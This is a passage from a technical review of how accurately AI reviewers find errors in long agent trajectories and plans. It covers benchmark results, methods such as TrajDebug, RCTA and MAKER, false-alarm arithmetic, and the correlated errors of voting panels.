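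Of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode did best. It gave 81.6% of steps the same label as the annotators but correctly located the first error in only 65.8% of records, counting as successes those in which it correctly reported no error. The gap arises partly because the labelling rule also counts every later step that depends on an error as harmful, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. A model that flags an error two steps late can therefore label most of the record correctly and still get the location of the first error wrong.

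Fan and colleagues also scored the models on the longest quarter of the records in each of the four collections. Step labelling was 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points worse there, and locating the first error was 10.8 to 21.7 points worse. Frontier models generally declined less than small open ones. Gemini 3 Flash lost a lot of accuracy on these longer records with its reasoning mode off, but stayed fairly steady with it on.

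Taking the longest quarter within each collection keeps the type of task the same but not the share of failed runs. In three of the four collections, failed records are longer than successful ones, so the longest quarter probably contains more failures. Failed web-research records, for example, average 7.8 steps, compared with 4.0 for successful ones. Even the strongest models tended to label too many steps correct, which hurts their scores much more on failed records than on successful ones. The larger share of failures may therefore explain some of the drop.

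Across the four collections, accuracy did not fall steadily as records got longer. On average, the 20 models located the first error in 63% of the multi-hop question records (3.6 steps on average), 44% of the web research records (6.5 steps), 42% of the function-calling records (10.4 steps) and 52% of the customer service records (14.2 steps).

### Seven sets of failed records in order of length

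Qi and colleagues tested seven models on finding critical errors in a wider range of records. They used both parts of Who&When, which are 126 logs from agent teams that an algorithm assembled for each question and 58 logs, mostly much longer, from a single hand-built team, Magentic-One. They added three sets of runs from an earlier collection, AgentDebugBench, and two sets that they had labelled themselves for a new benchmark, TrajErrBench.

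Each model received a failed record, without the correct result, and had to name the critical step. The table shows the average for the seven models (GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-235B). The last column gives the skill score, which corrects for chance.

| Records | Number | Average steps | Critical error found | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
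| Who&When, assembled teams | 126 | 8.7 | 39.8% | 0.26 |
| AgentDebugBench, web research | 49 | 28.7 | 30.0% | 0.28 |
| TrajErrBench, customer service | 400 | 29.3 | 45.7% | 0.44 |
| Who&When, hand-built team | 58 | 51.6 | 18.0% | 0.14 |
| AgentDebugBench, online shopping | 50 | 51.8 | 22.3% | 0.21 |
| AgentDebugBench, simulated household tasks | 100 | 60.0 | 13.1% | 0.12 |
| TrajErrBench, coding | 86 | 119.7 | 14.0% | 0.13 |

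Models did worse on the four sets that average more than 50 steps than on the three shorter ones, but the decline is uneven. They found critical errors more often in 29-step customer-service records than in nine-step records from assembled teams. The web-research and customer-service records are almost the same length, yet models' scores on them differ by 16 points. The coding records are on average twice as long as the household-task records, but accuracy on them was no lower.

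If two sets of equal length can differ by 16 points, a similar gap between a short set and a long one is weak evidence that length affects detection. The sets also differ in subject, how much activity counts as one step, and how reliable their labels are. For example, annotators agreed less on the coding records.

Missing information probably explains part of the low score on coding records. The rules that a customer service agent breaks are usually in the record, but a test that an agent's code fails may not be. Qi and colleagues showed their annotators suggestions from three of the seven models, which had received the correct specification and the details of the failure. These suggestions matched the final labels in 45% of the coding records on average, compared with 15% when the same models saw only the record. On customer service, the figures were 65% and 46%. Some of these differences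 arise because the annotators saw the suggestions before choosing the labels, but the extra information seems to have helped much more on the coding records.

Qi and colleagues also cut off text in the long records they gave to the directly prompted models, so a model may have missed an error because it never received the evidence. This would lower scores on long records even if the model's judgement did not worsen with length.

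Newer models do much better on these tasks. In 2025, GPT-4o, reading one step at a time, found 15.3% of critical errors in the half of Who&When with shorter logs and 8.8% in the half with longer logs. The best scores among the seven newer models, which read the logs whole, were 46.8% and 27.6%. Accuracy roughly tripled on both halves, so the gap between short and long logs did not close.

### Grouping records by length

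Researchers have also compared records grouped by length. Qi and colleagues report that the methods they tested against their own scored 35–50% on short records and below 15% on the longest. However, their groups combine records from different sets, so the short and long groups contain different tasks.

Xia and colleagues grouped the records in each half of Who&When by length. In their system, AgentLocate, one model proposes a critical step, and three copies of a model, each with a different prompt, review the proposal. AgentLocate then trains the first model on the reviews. The length analysis used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

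| Length group | Assembled teams | Critical error found | Hand-built team | Critical error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Under 2,000 tokens | 36% | Under 3,000 tokens | 50% |
| Second | 2,000–2,500 | 30% | 3,000–5,200 | 17% |
| Third | 2,500–2,900 | 40% | 5,200–12,000 | 0% |
| Longest | Over 2,900 | 45% | Over 12,000 | 0% |

Accuracy shows no clear trend with log length for the assembled teams, but their logs are all fairly similar in length. The hand-built team's logs vary much more, and AgentLocate found none of the critical errors in the two longest groups.

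The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the percentages imply only six logs in each of the hand-built team's groups. AgentLocate found four critical errors in the twelve shorter logs and none in the twelve longer ones. If length made no difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 9% of the time. Three rival methods found only three errors in total across all lengths, too few to show whether accuracy declines as logs get longer. Other models might also handle 12,000 tokens better than a small one does.

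### Records averaging 156 steps

LongRCA Bench has far more long records. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind Who&When, gathered its 1,140 failed records from software repair, terminal tasks, travel planning, service tasks and web browsing. Reviewers must name the earliest step that introduced an error that contributed to the failure and that the agents never repaired. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second carries it out, the instruction is the faulty step. Half of the records continue for at least 48 steps after the error, and 28% continue for more than 100.

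The researchers tested six methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The five existing methods found the right step in 30–36% of Who&When logs but only 3–13% of LongRCA Bench records. The researchers' own method, RCTA, fell from 42% to 24%. They note that the two datasets have different tasks and workflows, so the gap does not isolate the effect of length. They also sorted the LongRCA Bench records into five length groups. The table shows RCTA, a single prompt that gives the model the whole record, and ECHO, an older method that combines layered summaries with a vote.

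| Steps in record | Records | Whole record in one prompt | ECHO | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 290 | 21.4% | 27.9% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 211 | 6.2% | 11.4% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 212 | 2.8% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 215 | 0.9% | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 212 | 1.9% | 6.1% | 23.6% |

Every method did best on the shortest group, but much of that advantage may come from the kind of task. The 285 service and web-browsing records average 55 and 59 steps respectively, so they probably make up most of the shortest group. When given the whole record in one prompt, the model found 19% of the errors in service records and 17% in web-browsing records, compared with 4.5% in travel planning and 1.6% in software repair.

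Comparisons within a source are more informative because the task and workflow stay the same. In both travel planning and service tasks, all six methods did worse on the third of records with the most text than on the third with the least. The single-prompt method fell from 10.1% to 1.3% in travel planning and from 39% to 11% in service tasks. These drops are better evidence that long records are hard to review, although more complicated trips may also produce longer records. In software repair and web browsing, the pattern varied by method.

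The number of steps after the error had no consistent effect on detection. When more activity followed the errors, RCTA found more of them in travel-planning records (21% in the highest third, 16% in the lowest) but fewer in software-repair records (30% in the highest third, 54% in the lowest).

Stronger models did somewhat better on a fixed sample of 200 records. With the whole record in one prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash found 7.5% of the errors and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, found 17%. Doubtful labels account for some of the misses, since two human annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time.

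Finding the first mistake in a long record, rather than the critical one, is also hard. Rahman and colleagues turned part of their collection into a benchmark called Traverse, which pairs failed runs with successful ones. They tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best scores were 26.8% on software engineering, where records average about 28 steps, and 32.3% on computer use, where they average about 33. Accuracy fell further on longer records. The models also had trouble deciding whether a run had failed, and each either flagged too many successful runs or missed too many failed ones.

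### What methods built for long records recover

Methods designed for long records usually reduce what the model has to read at once and then look harder at a few candidate steps. TrajDebug, the method from Qi and colleagues, works in four stages:

1. A model writes detailed, medium and brief versions of each step, so that a reviewer can read nearby steps closely and distant ones in outline.
2. It looks for errors one step at a time. An error counts only if the model can quote both the mistaken claim and the passage that contradicts it.
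3. It groups errors that break the same rule or contradict the same fact. It then discards those that the agent repaired cheaply and those that left no trace in the outcome.
4. A final call chooses the critical error from the candidates that remain.

In the airline example, TrajDebug found 15 contradictions, grouped them into nine errors and kept four as candidates. From those it chose step 25, the same step the annotators had chosen.

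On the 86 coding records, TrajDebug with Qwen3-235B found 21 critical errors (24.4%), compared with 15 (17.4%) when the researchers prompted the same model directly. It found 13 without the shorter versions of steps and 14 without the check for repaired errors. The small numbers make each comparison uncertain, but TrajDebug beat direct prompting with the same model on all seven sets, by about eight percentage points on average. With a simple prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 did better than TrajDebug on the hand-built team's logs, and TrajDebug did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro on customer service.

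RCTA also narrows the search by having a model summarise the record in segments and list suspicious steps, then retrieving the original text of up to 80 of them. It adds earlier instructions that one agent gave another, so that the final model call can judge whether an error began in the instruction or in how it was carried out. RCTA found 24.1% of the errors in LongRCA Bench, and the next-best method, ECHO, found 13.2%. On the 200-record sample, RCTA found 27–31.5% with four large models but 13.5% with a smaller Qwen model.

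RCTA's verdicts are unstable, though. In three runs on the same 30 records, it scored 26.7%, 30.0% and 43.3%, and any two runs named the same step only 50–57% of the time. The model also often fails to pick out the error even when the text it receives contains it. When the researchers replaced the selected steps with evenly spaced excerpts, the error appeared much less often in the text given to the final call, but accuracy fell by only six points.

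Another option is to train a model on labelled records. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with four billion parameters, on steps from successful and failed runs. Scout located first mistakes more often than the six much larger models, and it also worked on scientific tasks it had not been trained on. When Scout chose the best of several attempts by an agent, the agent's success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a set of terminal tasks and from 75.6% to 78.0% on a set of software tasks.

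Such training needs step labels, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes as costly and often ambiguous. An earlier method, OAT, avoids them by learning the pattern of successful runs and flagging departures from it, but it does not use failed runs in training.

An inexact diagnosis can still be useful. When Qi and colleagues had an agent retry its failed tasks with feedback from TrajDebug, its average success rate rose from 78% to 89%. Feedback from a simple debugging prompt raised it to 87%, so the more accurate method added less than two points. The researchers did not test a retry without feedback, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt itself. On new tasks, where the agent received only lessons from earlier failures, TrajDebug's feedback raised success by an average of 5.7 points, while the simple prompt's lowered success on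 airline tasks and made no difference on coding tasks.

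## What do the measured trends predict for much longer plans?

The measured trends do not predict a particular accuracy for a plan of 1,000 steps. Most of the data come from solutions of 5 to 20 steps. A few datasets have longer records, such as the coding records averaging 120 steps and the LongRCA Bench records averaging 156, but they also cover different subjects from the short ones. The only sizeable test near 1,000 steps used 50 formal logic proofs, which are very different from plans in ordinary language.

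Researchers also tend to discard the longest material. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) excluded seven agent records longer than 200,000 characters because nobody reads that much in one pass. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents, current methods can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions but not plans of 50 to more than 500.

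### Three forecasts that fit the same short data

A curve fitted to short solutions does not determine how well a reviewer performs at 1,000 steps, because reviewers that look identical on short plans can differ widely on long ones. Suppose three reviewers each catch 80% of faulty steps and start with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the upper end of the range implied by Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on the long logic proofs. The first reviewer's false-alarm rate stays at 0.1%. The second's rises by 0.1 percentage points every hundred steps. The third's rises at the same pace until step 100, then stays at 0.2%.

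| False-alarm rate | Passes a sound 10-step plan | Passes a sound 100-step plan | Passes a sound 1,000-step plan | Names a first fault at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 99% | 90% | 37% | 49% |
| Keeps rising | 99% | 86% | 0.2% | 14% |
| Rises, then levels off | 99% | 86% | 14% | 31% |

At ten steps, the pass rates differ by about 0.05 percentage points. Telling the constant reviewer from the other two at 100 steps would take nearly 400 sound plans, even if the starting rate were known exactly. The other two reviewers behave identically up to 100 steps, so no amount of data on plans of that length or shorter could separate them.

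The evidence is mixed on which forecast is closest. The logic proofs fit a constant rate. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that agents' reliability falls faster with task duration than constant failure rates predict. This favours rising rates, but the paper concerns doing tasks, not reviewing them. Its explanation, that errors are positively correlated from step to step, is doubtful, because at the same average error rate, bunched errors leave more runs without errors.

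The LongRCA Bench results look more like levelling off, since RCTA, the method built for long records, did about equally well in every length group above 64 steps. But RCTA gives one verdict per record, so we can infer little from its steady score about its reliability on each step.

### How low the false-alarm rate has to be

A developer can turn the compounding formula round and ask what false-alarm rate a plan of a given length allows. To pass a sound plan of *n* steps 90% of the time, a step-by-step reviewer needs

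*f* = 1 − 0.9^(1/*n*)

The last column below gives how many sound steps the reviewer would have to accept without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate is low enough.

| Steps in the plan | Highest false-alarm rate per step | Sound steps needed to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 290 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 2,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 28,000 |

Some reviewers already meet the ten-step requirement. On ProcessBench's two hardest collections, o1-mini's results imply a rate of 0.5–1.2% per step, and Claude Fable 5's step-by-step results on the physics solutions imply roughly 0.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate on formal proofs would just meet the hundred-step requirement but is five to ten times too high for 1,000 steps. ProcessBench is too small to confirm a rate of 0.01%, since its sound solutions contain only about 8,000 steps.

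This requirement matters most when a flag stops the plan automatically. If a person checks each flag instead, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per sound step means an average of one false alarm in a thousand-step plan, which is easy to dismiss, while a rate of 2% means twenty. A reviewer that would reject most sound plans could therefore still be useful to someone who checks its objections.

### Plans with several faults

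A long plan will probably contain more than one fault, and this makes one kind of review easier and another harder. If a reviewer catches each fault with probability *s*, independently of the others, then for a plan with *m* faults

P(finds at least one) = 1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*

P(finds all) = *s*^*m*

A reviewer with a 95% chance of catching each fault is almost certain to find at least one of ten faults, but it finds all ten only 60% of the time, and all of fifty only 8% of the time. Even at a catch rate of 30%, a reviewer finds at least one of ten faults 97% of the time. To find every fault 90% of the time, a reviewer needs a catch rate of 99% for ten faults and 99.8% for fifty.

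A reviewer whose approval lets a plan go ahead has to find every fault that could cause serious harm. This is harder than deciding whether the plan needs more work, which only requires finding one fault. Most benchmarks provide little evidence about the harder task, because a reviewer could score well on both detection and exact localisation while missing most of the faults in a long plan.

Hard2Verify comes closer because its labels cover every step. Eight runs of Barkallah and colleagues' block method found about 90% of its faulty steps. At that rate, a reviewer checking a plan with ten independent faults would find all of them 35% of the time.

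Repeated rounds of review and repair could help a great deal. Suppose a planner fixes everything the reviewer finds, without adding new faults, and sends the plan back for a second review. If the second round again has a 95% chance of catching each remaining fault, independently of the first, the two rounds together catch every fault 97.5% of the time in a plan with ten faults and 88% of the time in a plan with fifty. If the reviewer misses the same faults again, the second round adds nothing.

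### How a plan differs from a solved problem

A reviewer can check the solution to a mathematics problem by working out the answer for itself and comparing the two, but a plan to move a company's records to a new system has no such answer. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, a trusted answer helped reviewers mostly by exposing wrong conclusions. Scores on problems with answers therefore overestimate how well reviewers would check plans, especially when the test supplies the answer.

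Nobody has yet carried out the steps of a plan, so a reviewer has no results to consult. To see how much such results could reveal, Wang and colleagues had separate instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The original error entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, some observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed, though in most of these cases no agent acted on it. A reviewer reading the record afterwards can use that evidence, which a reviewer of a plan doesn't have, so in this respect scores on agent records overestimate how well reviewers would find errors in plans.

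In another respect, those scores are too pessimistic. A plan is much shorter than the record of carrying it out, because it contains no tool output or abandoned attempts. Its reviewer also doesn't have to work out which of several mistakes caused a failure, a task that accounts for much of the difficulty in the 120-step coding records.

Faults may also lie in how steps combine. Two steps can each be reasonable but spend the same money or depend on each other in a circle. A plan of 10 steps has 45 pairs, a plan of 100 has 4,950, and a plan of 1,000 has 499,500. Most pairs don't interact, but a reviewer has to know which ones do. The compounding formula counts only one judgement per step, so its estimates are too optimistic for plans whose steps interact.

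Some faults are missing steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest kind of error for both models and people to detect in flawed reasoning chains. With a general prompt, models detected 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. A prompt that listed kinds of error raised detection to 79% with the same false-alarm rate. A prompt aimed at omissions reached 90% but flagged half of sound chains. Tests that contain only faulty steps, and no missing ones, therefore also overstate detection, though the gains from better prompts suggest that reviewers can catch some of the omissions they would otherwise miss.

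Finally, a capable planner makes subtler mistakes than the small open models that wrote ProcessBench's solutions. The reviewer may also have the same blind spots as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Benchmark scores overstate how well the reviewer will detect faulty steps if the planner is stronger than the models that wrote the benchmark's solutions and the reviewer has not improved to match.

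### Models trained to check long plans

Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026) directly tested plan checking at different lengths in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Given a starting state, a goal and a plan, the model had to judge whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached the goal.

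In one puzzle, the actions put coloured balls into bags or take them out. Under one set of rules, a plan may add a colour only if the bag lacks it and remove a colour only if the bag has it. A model can then tell whether a colour is in the bag by counting additions and removals, and accuracy stayed high on the longer plans. Under looser rules, a plan may include actions that do nothing. The model then has to find the last action that made a difference, and accuracy fell as plans grew.

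In another puzzle, pressing a light switches that light and its neighbours on or off. When the effect of an action depended on which lights were already on, the models did no better than chance. The same models generalised perfectly to longer plans when the researchers wrote a separate action for every combination of lights.

Longer plans lowered accuracy in some versions of a puzzle but not in others. Sarrof and colleagues also prove that models of this design can learn to check plans of any length for some kinds of rules but should not be expected to for others. The experiments are a weak guide to the accuracy of current critics, though, because the models were small and did not write out intermediate steps. A large critic can track the state after each action, and an ordinary program can check a formal plan exactly.

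Length and structure also varied together in another of Arkoudas and Batzoglou's proof-checking tasks. Top models did well on most families of problems. The clearest exception was a family of much longer proofs, which also contained very large formulas.

Published tests of people checking plans of hundreds of steps appear to be missing.

### Reasons for a more hopeful forecast

Reviewers are improving quickly, as the newer models' scores on the Who&When logs show. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that repeatedly checks and revises its own Olympiad proofs. The paper reports that the checker seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch any that got through. This result is more hopeful than that of the test in which GPT-5 accepted some bad Olympiad proofs, but the proofs in both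 cases were far shorter than a thousand-step plan.

Many local errors also do no lasting harm. The agents that Qi and colleagues studied repaired 62% of their non-critical mistakes, so a plan can succeed even if its reviewer misses some faults, provided that whoever carries it out notices them. Wang and colleagues' results are less encouraging, since in 31% of their runs an agent or tool flagged a problem but the error remained. However, they studied only failed runs, which leaves out most cases where recovery worked.

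The strongest evidence that a system can stay accurate over a very long task comes from doing a task rather than reviewing one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER completed them all without a mistake. It gives each move to a fresh call of a small model, which sees only the strategy and the current position. It samples answers until one leads the others by three votes, and discards answers that are too long or badly formatted because these tend to be wrong.

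If each answer is right with probability *p*, and an answer wins when it leads by *k* votes, the chance that a step comes out right is at least

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, accepting an answer once it leads by two votes gives a 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. Requiring a lead of four gives a 99% chance over a million steps. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer plans need few extra votes per step, provided repeated answers rarely make the same mistake. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their model twice on 10,000 sampled moves in this puzzle, no move went wrong both times.

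### When repeated checks make the same mistakes

The same voting method failed on a much shorter puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026, *LEAD*). With voting, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of the 143-move puzzles, 16% of the 168-move ones and none of the 195-move ones. Its mistakes clustered on a few hard moves, where it was wrong more than half the time, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. When the model also had to work out the next eight moves, and the researchers combined overlapping attempts, it solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles.

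*Odds Law* (2026) gives the general rule that, as the number of voters grows, a majority's error rate approaches the share of cases on which the voters are more often wrong than right. Voting removes random slips but not a misunderstanding that the voters share. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) found the same in step-by-step checks of mathematics. On one task with altered solutions, majority voting cut the score of the open model GPT-OSS 20B from 76% to 32%.

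Whether a second review helps therefore depends on how often two reviewers miss the same fault. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) had 28 models give yes-or-no verdicts on facts, grade-school mathematics solutions, short programs and common misconceptions. They estimated the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the models tend to err on the same cases. The median correlation was 1.00 between repeated runs of one model, and the average was about 0.6 between models from different families.

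If the correlation between voters is 0.6, even an unlimited number of them leaves much of the error in place. Li and Hai's formula implies that such a panel would reduce the error rate from 20% to 14% if each member were right 80% of the time, and from 5% to 1.7% if each were right 95% of the time.

Stronger models may share more mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Three frontier models from different companies were right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, compared with about 0.2 among weaker open models. At a correlation of 0.21, a panel of ten judges provides about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

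*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result with nine models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of short statements related to each other, and the whole panel did no better than its best member. However, the correct answers were majority opinions among 100 people, who disagreed on many items. Models that shared a defensible minority reading counted as sharing an error, so the test may overstate how often models make the same real mistakes.

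None of these panels reviewed plans, but their figures can be used to estimate how much a second review would help. One reviewer who catches 95% of faults would find every fault in a plan with 50 of them 8% of the time. Two such reviewers would together find every fault 88% of the time if their misses were independent, but only 23% of the time if their misses had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured.

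Huang and colleagues found that majority voting hardly changed a model's ability to judge proofs, while rejecting a proof as soon as any reading found a flaw steadily improved it. A subtle error may show up in only one of several readings, and a majority vote would overrule that reading. On a thousand-step plan, though, rejecting after any objection would lead to many false rejections. If each reading had independent false alarms at 0.1% per step, a sound plan would pass three readings 5% of the time, compared with 37% for a single reading. Someone would therefore have to check the objections before rejecting the plan.
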